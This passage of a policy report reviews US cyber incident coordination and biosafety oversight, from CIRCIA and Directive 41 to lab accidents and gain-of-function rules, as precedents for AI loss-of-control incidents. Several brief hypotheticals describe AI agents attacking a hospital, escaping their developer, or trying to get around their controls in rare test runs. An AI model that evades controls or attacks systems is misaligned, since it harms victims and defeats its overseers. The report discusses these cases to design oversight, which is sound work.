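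The final rule may reduce some of the duplication. A company that already reports to another agency may not have to report again if that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). But each agency has to sign an agreement, and CIRCIA adds another reporting duty for companies whose regulators don't.

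The director can't make those regulators change their rules. Many of the rules rest on separate statutes, and independent commissions such as the SEC have traditionally made their own decisions. In 2024 Sens. Gary Peters and James Lankford proposed a bill that would have created a committee led by the National Cyber Director and required independent regulators to take part. Congress didn't pass it that session.

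CIRCIA is also a poor fit for loss of control because it covers incidents that a company experiences on its own systems. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital might have to report the attack. The agent's developer would know far more, but might not have to report unless the agent had also compromised the developer's systems.

### CISA's lost staff

Coordination depends on the agencies that do the work, and CISA, the main one, shrank quickly. About 1,000 people left it in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Around 600 of them took a buyout, and almost all senior officials had left by June 2025. The White House then proposed a budget that would have cut CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649. Administration officials argued that the agency's work on misinformation had strayed into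 censorship.

The effect of the staffing cuts on security is harder to measure than the number of departures. CISA ended its funding for outside election security programs and mostly stopped supporting state and local election officials. It also lost David Stern, the main force behind a program that notifies organizations about ransomware. In August 2026, House Democrats asked GAO to study the consequences and wrote that little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost knowledge (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The delay to the CIRCIA rule came after the cuts, but industry objections also slowed the rule, so the cuts may not be the cause.

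The administration has since started rebuilding. By late November 2026 CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had estimated in June that hiring about 600 could take a year. Security clearances slow hiring, and in September about 250 prospective employees were waiting for theirs.

ONCD had little chance of preventing any of this. The law requires the director to check agencies' budgets against the national strategy, but the director works for the president, who wanted the cuts. The office also had no confirmed director at the time, because the Senate didn't confirm Cairncross until August 2025.

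### What the statute changed

The 2021 law did fix the problem Bolton exposed, that a national security adviser could end the coordinator's job with a staff announcement. Only Congress can abolish ONCD, and the office has survived a change of party in the White House. Congress can also question a confirmed official about the strategy, and the public has had a plan that lists responsible agencies and deadlines.

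It did less to settle who was in charge. Biden had already appointed Anne Neuberger as a deputy national security adviser for cyber issues before he nominated Inglis, so the White House had two senior officials with overlapping jobs. Inglis resigned in February 2023, weeks before the White House released the strategy, and the Senate did not confirm his successor until December. ONCD has lacked a confirmed director for close to two of its first six years. In November 2026 Trump nominated Kirsten Davies to lead it.

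The law also left the director dependent on agencies' cooperation, which is why planning improved more than the reporting rules did. An AI coordinator with the same powers would probably have a harder time, because the agencies it coordinated would have no enforceable rules for frontier developers. Congress could give that coordinator somewhat more influence than ONCD has by letting it certify agencies' budgets, as the drug czar can.

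## Who leads when a major cyberattack happens

Agencies respond to a serious cyberattack under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama signed on July 26, 2016. Obama divided the work into three tasks and named a lead for each, rather than putting one agency in charge of the whole response. MeriTalk reported that his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, said this would help answer a question companies often asked her after an attack: "who do I call for help?"

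### Directive 41, step by step

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) applies to any event that harms or imminently threatens a computer network or the information on it. The first agency to learn of such an event must quickly notify the others. Agencies then do three jobs at the same time.

| Task | Lead | What the lead does |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI | Collects evidence, identifies and disrupts the attacker, finds other victims |
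| Asset response | Homeland Security, now through CISA | Helps victims repair and protect their systems, warns others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the DNI | Combines what agencies know about the threat and identifies what they don't |

A federal agency that is itself a victim also has to keep its own operations going. A private company does that without the government.

The split separates two jobs that can conflict. Investigators may want to leave an infected computer running so they can study the attacker, while the victim wants to clean it and get back to work. Responders have to balance these aims, and neither the FBI nor CISA can overrule the other.

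Most incidents don't need a special coordinating team. For "significant" incidents, meaning those likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. This temporary team normally includes the three lead agencies and the sector agencies for the affected industries. A White House committee can order the creation of a group, or at least two agencies can request it. The government must also form a group if an attack hits infrastructure that the Homeland Security secretary has already identified as critical enough that a cyberattack on it could cause a regional or national catastrophe.

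The coordination group shares information, plans the recovery and coordinates public statements. It has no powers of its own, because each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment. Disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group, a White House committee. *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", the committee's chair, so the committee could continue after Bolton eliminated the coordinator's job in 2018. The coordination group dissolves when an incident no longer needs more than one agency. The committee's chair must then order a review of the response, with a report due within 30 days.

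Directive 41 combines two of the three structures, with lead agencies handling the response and the White House settling disputes. It plans for an outside attacker, so it doesn't specify which agency would deal with a developer whose own AI agent caused the damage.

For military and intelligence networks, by contrast, the Pentagon and the DNI each manage both the pursuit of the attacker and the repairs on their own systems. In June 2026 President Trump issued a policy that lets the NSA director send emergency directives to agencies that run national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*. CISA has a similar power over ordinary civilian systems.

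The White House's role in this arrangement may also change soon. On November 25, 2026, the White House announced that it would put its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. ONCD will join the new structure, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. That would bring the officials who plan for attacks closer to those who manage the response. The White House gave no completion date.

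### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

In each of the four major incidents below, agencies formed a group within weeks of public disclosure, but some attacks took much longer to detect than others. The SolarWinds hackers went unnoticed for almost two years, while Colonial Pipeline's attackers revealed themselves after about a week.

| Incident | Intrusion began | Discovery | Public disclosure | Federal group |
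|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019 | November 2020 | December 2020 | Announced December 16, 2020 |
| Microsoft Exchange | January 2021 | January 2021 | March 2, 2021 | First met March 16, 2021 |
| Colonial Pipeline | April 29, 2021 | May 7, 2021 | May 7–8, 2021 | Interagency group led by the Energy Department, within days |
| Salt Typhoon | 2023 or earlier | Mid-2024 | September 2024 | October 2024 |

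Many federal agencies monitored their networks with Orion, software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and, in February 2020, hid malicious code in a file that customers later installed with Orion updates. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks, then contacted the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code and that the attackers compromised fewer than 100, according to GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Nine federal agencies were among the victims.

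The private security firm FireEye, not a federal agency, discovered the campaign after the attackers broke into its own network. CISA's main system for detecting intrusions into civilian agencies looked mostly for known patterns, and this attack was new.

The government moved quickly once the attack was public. On December 13, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion systems. On December 16, the FBI, CISA and the DNI's office announced their coordination group. By December 24, CISA had released a free tool for finding traces of the attackers, and on January 5 the group said the attack was probably Russian.

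By January 2021, hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were using previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft's software for running email on an organization's own computers. Outside researchers found some of the flaws that month and told Microsoft. Microsoft estimated that about 400,000 customers were at risk. CISA issued an emergency directive on March 3, the day after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, but the coordination group didn't meet for another two weeks. By then criminals were using the same flaws. All 23 large civilian agencies that reported to CISA said they had patched or disconnected their servers.

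Many private victims had not removed the attackers' "web shells", small scripts that let the attackers back in even after a patch. On April 9 the Justice Department got a warrant that let the FBI delete these scripts from victims' servers across the United States. Cleaning up a victim's computer is the kind of work Directive 41 assigns to CISA, but only a law enforcement agency could get a warrant to do it without first asking the owner. The directive named a lead agency for each task but did not give it every power the task required, so the agencies had to rely on each other's powers.

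### What agencies told GAO

GAO reviewed both responses and published its findings in January 2022. Officials praised the coordination groups mainly as a place to meet. The groups met daily at first and then a few times a week, which let the agencies work from the same information. An FBI official said this helped the bureau quickly send victims technical advice prepared with other agencies.

Officials also credited private companies, whose information helped the government see how far the SolarWinds attack had spread and how many Exchange servers still needed patches. About ten companies were formal partners in the Exchange group, a larger role than companies had played before. The government needed them because they ran the affected networks and sold the affected software.

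Difficulty sharing information slowed the agencies down. Intelligence agencies, investigators and companies worked with different levels of classification, and CISA had trouble passing on material from law enforcement. The agencies' only shared channel was email, and staff had to distribute information by hand.

Missing evidence was the other problem. Investigators reconstruct an attack from network logs, which record who connected to a system and what they did. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, although the SolarWinds attackers had been inside for months before anyone noticed. Of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their own reviews, eight said a quick response had been prevented by gaps in their logs, which no coordination group could fill afterward.

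These findings come mostly from officials judging their own work, and half of the 24 agencies GAO asked had no completed review to provide. The complaints are probably more reliable than the praise, since officials had little reason to invent problems with their own logs. Agencies also gave Congress little information. Only five of the 24 declared SolarWinds a "major incident", and 16 of the other 19 did not explain to GAO why they had not.

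The required reviews were also uneven. National Security Council staff spent 60 days reviewing the SolarWinds response but restricted the results to official use. Several officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of the Exchange response, although the annex requires one after every coordination group dissolves.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast. On April 29, 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide got into its business network with a leaked password for an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. Employees found a ransom note on May 7, and the company shut down 5,500 miles of pipeline because it feared the attack would spread to the systems that moved the fuel. The next day, it paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, about $4.4 million.

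Colonial called the FBI, which brought in CISA. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told senators on May 11 that he didn't think Colonial would have contacted his agency if the FBI hadn't, and that CISA was still waiting for technical details. Colonial had found someone to call, as Monaco intended, but CISA, the agency responsible for warning other pipeline companies, depended on the FBI to involve it.

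Directive 41 barely covers gasoline, and the White House gave the Energy Department the lead in the federal response. Other agencies kept their own powers. The Transportation Department relaxed limits on fuel truck drivers' hours, the EPA waived some fuel rules, and in June the FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin paid as ransom. Colonial restarted the pipeline on May 12, after panic buying had emptied many gas stations.

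Putting the Energy Department in charge made sense because the main danger to the public was a fuel shortage, which the department understood and the FBI did not. The White House could also make that choice within days, without changing a law. But it had to improvise, and a company following Directive 41 could not have predicted the choice. The government also had no mandatory cybersecurity rules for pipelines when the attack happened. The Transportation Security Administration issued its first ones later that month.

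### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese state hackers who got into American telephone networks. According to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, US officials have alleged that the group targeted nine telecom companies, including Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen, and stole audio from intercepted calls and many call records. Anne Neuberger, Biden's White House cyber adviser, said the hackers had recorded calls of "very senior" political figures.

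The government formed a coordination group in October 2024, within weeks of the first press reports. By then the hackers had probably been inside the telecom networks for at least a year. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, later said that her agency had seen the same hackers on federal networks before anyone understood the scale of the telecom campaign. That evidence helped investigators, but CISA could not search a telephone company's network without the company's permission.

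CISA had also been warned about the underlying weakness in a June 2022 report it commissioned, which described "major structural vulnerabilities" in telecom networks that attackers could exploit from anywhere in the world. The agency withheld it from the public for four years, according to a Bloomberg account that CNA relayed in November 2026. Sen. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. Congress might not have acted, though, and publishing the details could have helped attackers. Those reasons could justify keeping parts of the report secret, but they weakly justify withholding all of it for so long.

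How well the response worked is disputed. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, credits cooperation between companies and the FBI with containing the hackers inside the United States and alerting 80 other countries. She attributes much of this to a 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. Brown works at a law firm that advises businesses and favors renewing the law, so her account is probably generous. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November until January 30, 2026, and extended it again in February until September 30, 2026.

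Later discoveries suggest that "containment" was too strong a word. In mid-2025 it emerged that the hackers had spent almost a year inside state National Guard networks. In December 2025 officials discovered another intrusion, into email systems used by congressional committee staff, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. A House investigation found in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies still had equipment or network connections in the United States despite earlier federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*.

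Washington has been slow to change the rules. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership. In September 2026 Sens. Mark Warner and Ted Cruz proposed a group of officials and companies to write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Directive 41 gave the FBI, CISA and the DNI's office clear jobs during the response, but none of them could require telephone companies to fix their networks afterward.

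### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Investigating an attack is a separate job from stopping it, and the people best placed to investigate thoroughly often have reasons not to. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that companies have to protect their reputations and legal position, that the security firms they hire depend on them for business, and that governments also struggle to investigate themselves.

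After SolarWinds, President Biden ordered Homeland Security to create a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates the causes of plane crashes and other transport accidents, publishes its findings, and recommends changes without punishing anyone. Airlines and regulators adopt most of its recommendations, partly because it explains its evidence in public.

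The Cyber Safety Review Board began work in February 2022, with members from government and industry. President Biden had ordered it to review the SolarWinds hack first, but the Department of Homeland Security had it review the newer Log4j vulnerability instead. The board published three reports.

1. Log4j, July 2022. Log4j is a free piece of software that programmers build into thousands of other products. A flaw found in late 2021 let attackers take over computers that used it. The board knew of no major attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, because many organizations didn't know which of their products contained it.
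2. Lapsus$, August 2023. This loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, broke into large companies with simple methods such as tricking phone companies into transferring an employee's number. The board urged companies to stop relying on text messages to confirm users' identities.
3. Microsoft Exchange Online, April 2024. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organizations, including the account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

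The third report also shows why detection depends on preparation. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs, which many other customers didn't have, and had written its own alert for unusual mailbox access. Microsoft later made more of those logs available at no extra charge. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

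The board got this result without the NTSB's legal protections. It had no subpoena power and few staff, and its members had other jobs. It rested on an executive order, which any president could reverse. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) called for insulating such a body from changes of government. Homeland Security had already proposed writing the board into law, but Congress did not do so.

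On January 20, 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. A memo from the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The board was still investigating Salt Typhoon at the time. The department said former members could reapply. Troy Edgar, Trump's nominee for deputy secretary, told senators the next month that the board would return "at the right time", as MeriTalk reported.

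Four Democratic senators asked for the Cyber Safety Review Board to be reinstated in May 2025. They wrote that the dismissals of its members were depriving the public of a fuller account of the hacks, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*. The Department of Homeland Security does not seem to have appointed a new board by late 2026. The dismissed board never reviewed SolarWinds, the 2021 Exchange attack or Colonial Pipeline, and it didn't finish its work on Salt Typhoon.

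The closest proposed replacement is the National Cyber and AI Investigations Board in the House Republicans' ROOT CAUSE Act. A statute would protect it better than an executive order protected its predecessor. But the board would be part of CISA, so it would sometimes have to investigate that agency's own mistakes, such as withholding the 2022 telecom report. The NTSB had the same problem when it began inside the Transportation Department, alongside the agency that regulates airlines, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975.

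## Who oversees dangerous biological research

A laboratory accident is the nearest parallel to an AI system escaping its developer because, unlike most cyberattacks, it starts inside the institution doing the research. The United States has one program with strong legal power over laboratories, but it covers only the pathogens and toxins on a list. Most other federal biosafety rules apply to a laboratory only if its institution takes federal money.

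### The Federal Select Agent Program

In 1995 an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating shipments of dangerous pathogens. In 2002, after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used them.

Two agencies jointly run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, handles human pathogens. The Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) handles those that threaten livestock and crops. A laboratory working with a pathogen that threatens both people and animals can register with either agency. The program's list has roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacteria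 that cause anthrax.

A laboratory must register before it acquires a listed agent, and the FBI checks the background of everyone who will have access to it. Inspectors come at least once every three years and can arrive unannounced. The laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. Anyone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) counted 196 inspections in 2024. The CDC carried out 119 of them, APHIS 24, and the two agencies did the other 53 together. The program also denied 18 people access to listed agents that year. In 2025 it took an average of 19 business days to send a laboratory its final inspection report.

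The program can also stop work, even at a military laboratory. In July 2019 the CDC halted research on listed agents at the Army's main infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with how the institute decontaminated wastewater. Some of the research resumed that November. In 2026 no federal AI office had comparable power over a developer, unless it could interpret export controls broadly enough to provide that power.

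### Work outside the rules

For pathogens that aren't on the list, the main biosafety rules come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research. These rules cover research with engineered genetic material and are a condition of NIH funding. In August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed extending them to all laboratory research with known or potential biohazards, but the revised rules would still bind only institutions that NIH supports. The 1986 biotechnology framework doesn't fill this gap, because it mainly covers products and field trials.

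| Rule | What it covers | Does it bind a private laboratory with no federal money? |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent regulations | Listed pathogens and toxins | Yes |
| NIH biosafety rules | Engineered genetic material | No |
| July 2026 policy on high-risk research | Work that could make biological agents more dangerous | No, only "strongly encouraged" to follow it |
| Workplace safety law | Hazards to employees | Yes, but it protects only the workers |

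A case in Reedley, California, shows a gap in this oversight. In December 2022 a city code inspector noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside, a company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests was keeping nearly 1,000 mice and containers with labels that named HIV, malaria and other diseases. The CDC found no evidence of listed agents, so it had little basis to act under the select agent rules. Nobody can be sure what the samples contained because the CDC did not test them, a decision a House committee later criticized. Federal prosecutors charged the operator over the test kits, not the pathogens.

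A list of dangerous pathogens is easy to enforce because it is clear whether a laboratory has one of them, such as anthrax. But the list misses any pathogen its writers left off, much as a computing threshold would have missed OpenAI's o1-mini. Conditions on federal grants cover more kinds of research, but they would have little effect on frontier AI developers, which rely on private money.

### Four accidents in two years

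In 2014 and 2015, federal laboratories had four serious lapses, three of which involved pathogens on the select agent list at leading institutions.

 The other happened at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that tests defenses against biological weapons.

| Lapse | What went wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax at the CDC, June 2014 | Staff used an unproven method to kill the bacteria, then sent samples to less secure laboratories | A CDC worker who saw bacteria growing on a leftover plate |
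| Bird flu from the CDC, early 2014 | The CDC sent out a mild flu strain contaminated with a deadly one | An Agriculture Department laboratory whose chickens died |
| Smallpox, July 2014 | Six vials from the 1950s sat in a storage room on the NIH campus | Food and Drug Administration staff clearing out the room |
| Anthrax from Dugway, May 2015 | Radiation failed to kill all the spores that the Army shipped as dead | A private company in Maryland that received some |

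Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The CDC said about 75 of its employees might have been exposed to anthrax, and on July 11, 2014, it halted shipments from its high-security laboratories. At least two of the smallpox vials held live virus, although international rules allow only two sites, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, to keep it. CDC leaders learned of the bird flu mistake about six weeks after the Agriculture Department told the laboratory responsible.

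Dugway's mistake spread furthest. The site sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years, according to a GAO account quoted by Food Safety News (2017). The Army irradiated each batch and then tested a small portion for survivors. If a batch still had ten live spores and the testers grew 5% of it, they would find none of the ten about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and declare the batch dead. Tests of AI models can miss rare behavior in the same way. If a model tries to get around its controls once in every 1,000 runs, 100 test runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

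Routine inspections found none of the four lapses. Three were found by chance, either by an outside laboratory or by someone clearing a room, which is a strong argument for requiring everyone who handles a dangerous material or a dangerous AI model to report problems. Inspections are still useful, since inspectors found the failures at Fort Detrick.

The government couldn't easily learn from its mistakes either. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how often laboratories had failed to kill pathogens they believed dead between 2003 and 2015. The Select Agent Program's reporting forms had no question about such failures. The program knew of 10 incidents, and GAO found 11 more.

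### GAO's two findings

GAO had warned about a lack of leadership long before these accidents. The number of registered laboratories at biosafety level 3, the level for pathogens that can cause serious disease through the air, grew from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), GAO concluded that "no single regulatory agency has specific responsibility for biosafety in all high-containment laboratories". Each agency had built the laboratories it thought it needed, and none knew the total risk or whether the country had too many.

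GAO wanted the president's national security adviser to name one body to evaluate the whole system periodically. That body would have been a coordinator rather than a regulator. In July 2014, after five years of warnings and days after the CDC disclosed its accidents, GAO again reported that no federal body was responsible for planning and oversight, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

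In *Oversight of High-Containment Biological* (2009), the Congressional Research Service set out options for Congress and noted that tighter controls could put American industry at a disadvantage, because scientists use the same containment technology worldwide. AI companies make the same objection to regulation. The service also left open which agency should carry out any new rules.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) judged the Select Agent Program against five features of good oversight: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the power to enforce. The program was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw, because the CDC and APHIS, which run the program, also have their own laboratories that handle listed agents. The two agencies reduce this conflict by inspecting each other's laboratories. GAO compared this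 arrangement with the nuclear industry, whose federal regulator operates none of the plants it licenses. GAO also found that inspections might not target the riskiest work, and it made 11 recommendations.

The accidents are weak evidence that independence matters. Neither the CDC nor APHIS ran Dugway, yet their program failed to catch its faulty method for 12 years. Unsound science can mislead an independent inspector as easily as a compromised one. But after the CDC's anthrax accident, APHIS inspectors found anthrax material in an unlocked refrigerator in a CDC hallway, so an inspector from another agency found something the CDC had tolerated. An AI testing office in the Pentagon or the Energy Department would face a similar conflict of interest whenever it reviewed that department's own AI projects.

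### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The Select Agent Program regulates who may hold a pathogen and how safely they must handle it, but it mostly doesn't address whether an experiment is worth doing. That question became urgent in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, used NIH money to alter bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of this "gain-of-function" research say it helps prevent pandemics by letting scientists recognize dangerous strains early, while critics say an altered virus could escape and start one.

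Every federal response since then has worked through research funding.

| Policy | Research covered | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | The agencies paying for it |
| 2014 | The same experiments and agents | Universities and other institutions, with the funding agency |
| 2017 | Work expected to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen | A health department panel, before funding |
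| 2024 | Both of these types, with a longer list of agents | Institutions and the funding agency, and the department for the riskiest work |
| 2026 | Work on any biological agent that could have one of seven dangerous outcomes | One review body for the whole government |

After the 2014 accidents, the White House also paused new funding for some experiments on flu and two coronaviruses until December 2017. The application of the 2017 policy that followed depended heavily on how officials interpreted it. GAO found in 2023 that the health department hadn't explained what it meant by research "reasonably anticipated" to create a pathogen covered by the policy. Whether the policy applied also depended on who funded the research. In 2022, Boston University scientists combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it didn't have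 to clear the experiment with NIH because it had used its own funds.

The 2024 policy would have taken effect on May 6, 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. It also required agencies to suspend the most dangerous work in the meantime. The replacement came more than ten months late.

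### The rules in late 2026

The select agent regulations remain in force. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20 and published on July 28, now governs federally funded research. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that is likely to have one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines and recreating an extinct pathogen. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

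For a borderline project, the lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal might qualify, and the institution's committee helps weigh the risks and benefits. The funding agency then sends the proposal to a single "independent third-party review body", which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared harmless. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years.

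The policy partly closes the gap that the Boston experiment exposed. An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must now assess all its life sciences research and report risky privately funded projects once a year. Institutions that take none are only encouraged to do so, and according to the policy, stopping all such work would require a new statute. The policy does not cover purely computational research, such as designing a pathogen with software, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

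How much of this was working by early December is unclear. The review body was due by October 18 and agencies' guidance by November 17, though another passage in the policy allows until mid-January. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had flagged were to stay paused until both existed. About half of the 40 projects that agencies had paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

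Scientists disagree about whether the new approach is an improvement. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomed the decision to judge outcomes, because no list can anticipate every experiment. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The tuberculosis projects give some support to that worry, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

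### A review board in law

The new review body is less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and it only makes recommendations. The president's office makes the final decisions on how agencies carry out the policy, and a later president could abolish the body without Congress's approval.

The Risky Research Review Act, introduced in March 2025 by Sens. Rand Paul (R-Ky.) and Gary Peters (D-Mich.), would make this oversight firmer. It would create an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, to review proposals for high-risk research before the government funds them, according to The Lobby News' *Risky Research Review Act*. The board's decisions would bind the funding agencies. It could permit a project, pause it or require changes, according to PolicySoup's *Risky Research Review Act*.

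The best argument for the board is that an agency whose mission is to fund research has a reason to judge its own projects leniently. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict. A statute would also stop each administration from rewriting the rules. Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, and the White House withdrew it the day before it was due to take effect.

Scientists' objections to the July policy also apply to the board. The bill covers research that someone could misapply to pose a significant threat to the public, and reviewers could read that almost as broadly as the policy's "significant negative societal consequences". Researchers who can't tell in advance whether an experiment qualifies may avoid the subject. A single board could also delay research during an outbreak, when scientists need answers in days. And the president would appoint its members,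 so its independence would be uncertain now that the Supreme Court seems ready to let presidents dismiss commissioners.

The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill in July 2025, but as of June 2026 the full Senate had not voted on it. It will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The board would review only federally funded research, so it would have had no authority over the laboratory in Reedley.

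## Who leads in a pandemic or biological attack

Preventing laboratory accidents and responding to outbreaks are separate federal jobs with different leaders. By law, the secretary of health and human services leads the federal medical response to an emergency. But presidents have repeatedly moved overall command between departments and the White House, sometimes during an outbreak.

### The case for the vice president

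In October 2015 the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, chaired by former Sen. Joseph Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, recommended putting the vice president in charge of biodefense, which covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks. According to its report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, more than 50 political appointees had some part of the job, and nobody was responsible for all of it. The panel wanted the vice president to run a permanent council of departments and, together with the White House budget office, direct agencies' biodefense budget requests.

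The panel gave several examples of departments that struggled to lead one another. In 1977 President Carter told the health department to write a national strategy for pandemic flu. It never got the other departments to produce one, and the White House published a strategy in 2005. When H1N1 flu spread in the spring of 2009, the Senate hadn't yet confirmed a health secretary, so Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano took charge. Her department changed some of its rehearsed roles at the last minute and had limited success, and the White House took over. In 2014 President Obama passed over the health department's preparedness chief and named Ron Klain, a former chief of staff to two vice presidents, as temporary Ebola coordinator.

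These cases show that departments have trouble directing one another. They are weaker evidence for the panel's remedy, because a vice president has almost no executive power except what the president delegates to him. Unlike a civil servant, he also has to think about elections.

The FBI would also take a lead role in a deliberate attack, investigating it while the health department cared for the sick. But in the first days, nobody may know whether an outbreak is natural. When a Florida man fell ill with anthrax in October 2001, Health Secretary Tommy Thompson suggested he might have caught it by drinking from a stream. The cause turned out to be a letter containing spores. Investigators could face the same problem in an AI incident, because they may not know at first whether a person or a model is directing an attack.

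### The Health Secretary takes the lead

President Trump gave the lead to the Department of Health and Human Services. On September 18, 2018, he released the National Biodefense Strategy, which Congress had ordered two years earlier. Officials noted that the date was the anniversary of the anthrax attacks (White House, *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the National Biodefense Strategy*, 2018). An accompanying memorandum created a steering committee of eight agency heads, chaired by the health secretary. A coordination team inside his department would catalog every federal biodefense program and look for gaps, and agencies would use the results in their budget requests. Under the memorandum, the national security adviser still led policy coordination, and disputes went to the NSC's committees.

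Some outside experts praised the plan's breadth and the cabinet-level attention, according to CIDRAP's *White House shines high-level spotlight on biodefense*. Officials at all eight agencies later told GAO that the process for finding gaps was at least somewhat well designed.

Agency officials were much less sure what would happen after someone found a gap. GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* came out on February 19, 2020, when the coronavirus was already in the United States. It reported that the agencies had no clear process for making joint decisions and hadn't settled who would make or enforce them. Officials at four of the eight agencies were reluctant to move money away from their core missions, and officials at four said the steering committee had no authority over how agencies spent their budgets. Officials at only one agency thought the new bodies were well placed to assign new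 responsibilities.

The health department had also asked Congress for $5 million to run the process and didn't get it. Agencies were supposed to agree on roles and measures of progress by mid-January 2019, 120 days after the strategy's release. A year later, NSC staff still hadn't approved them.

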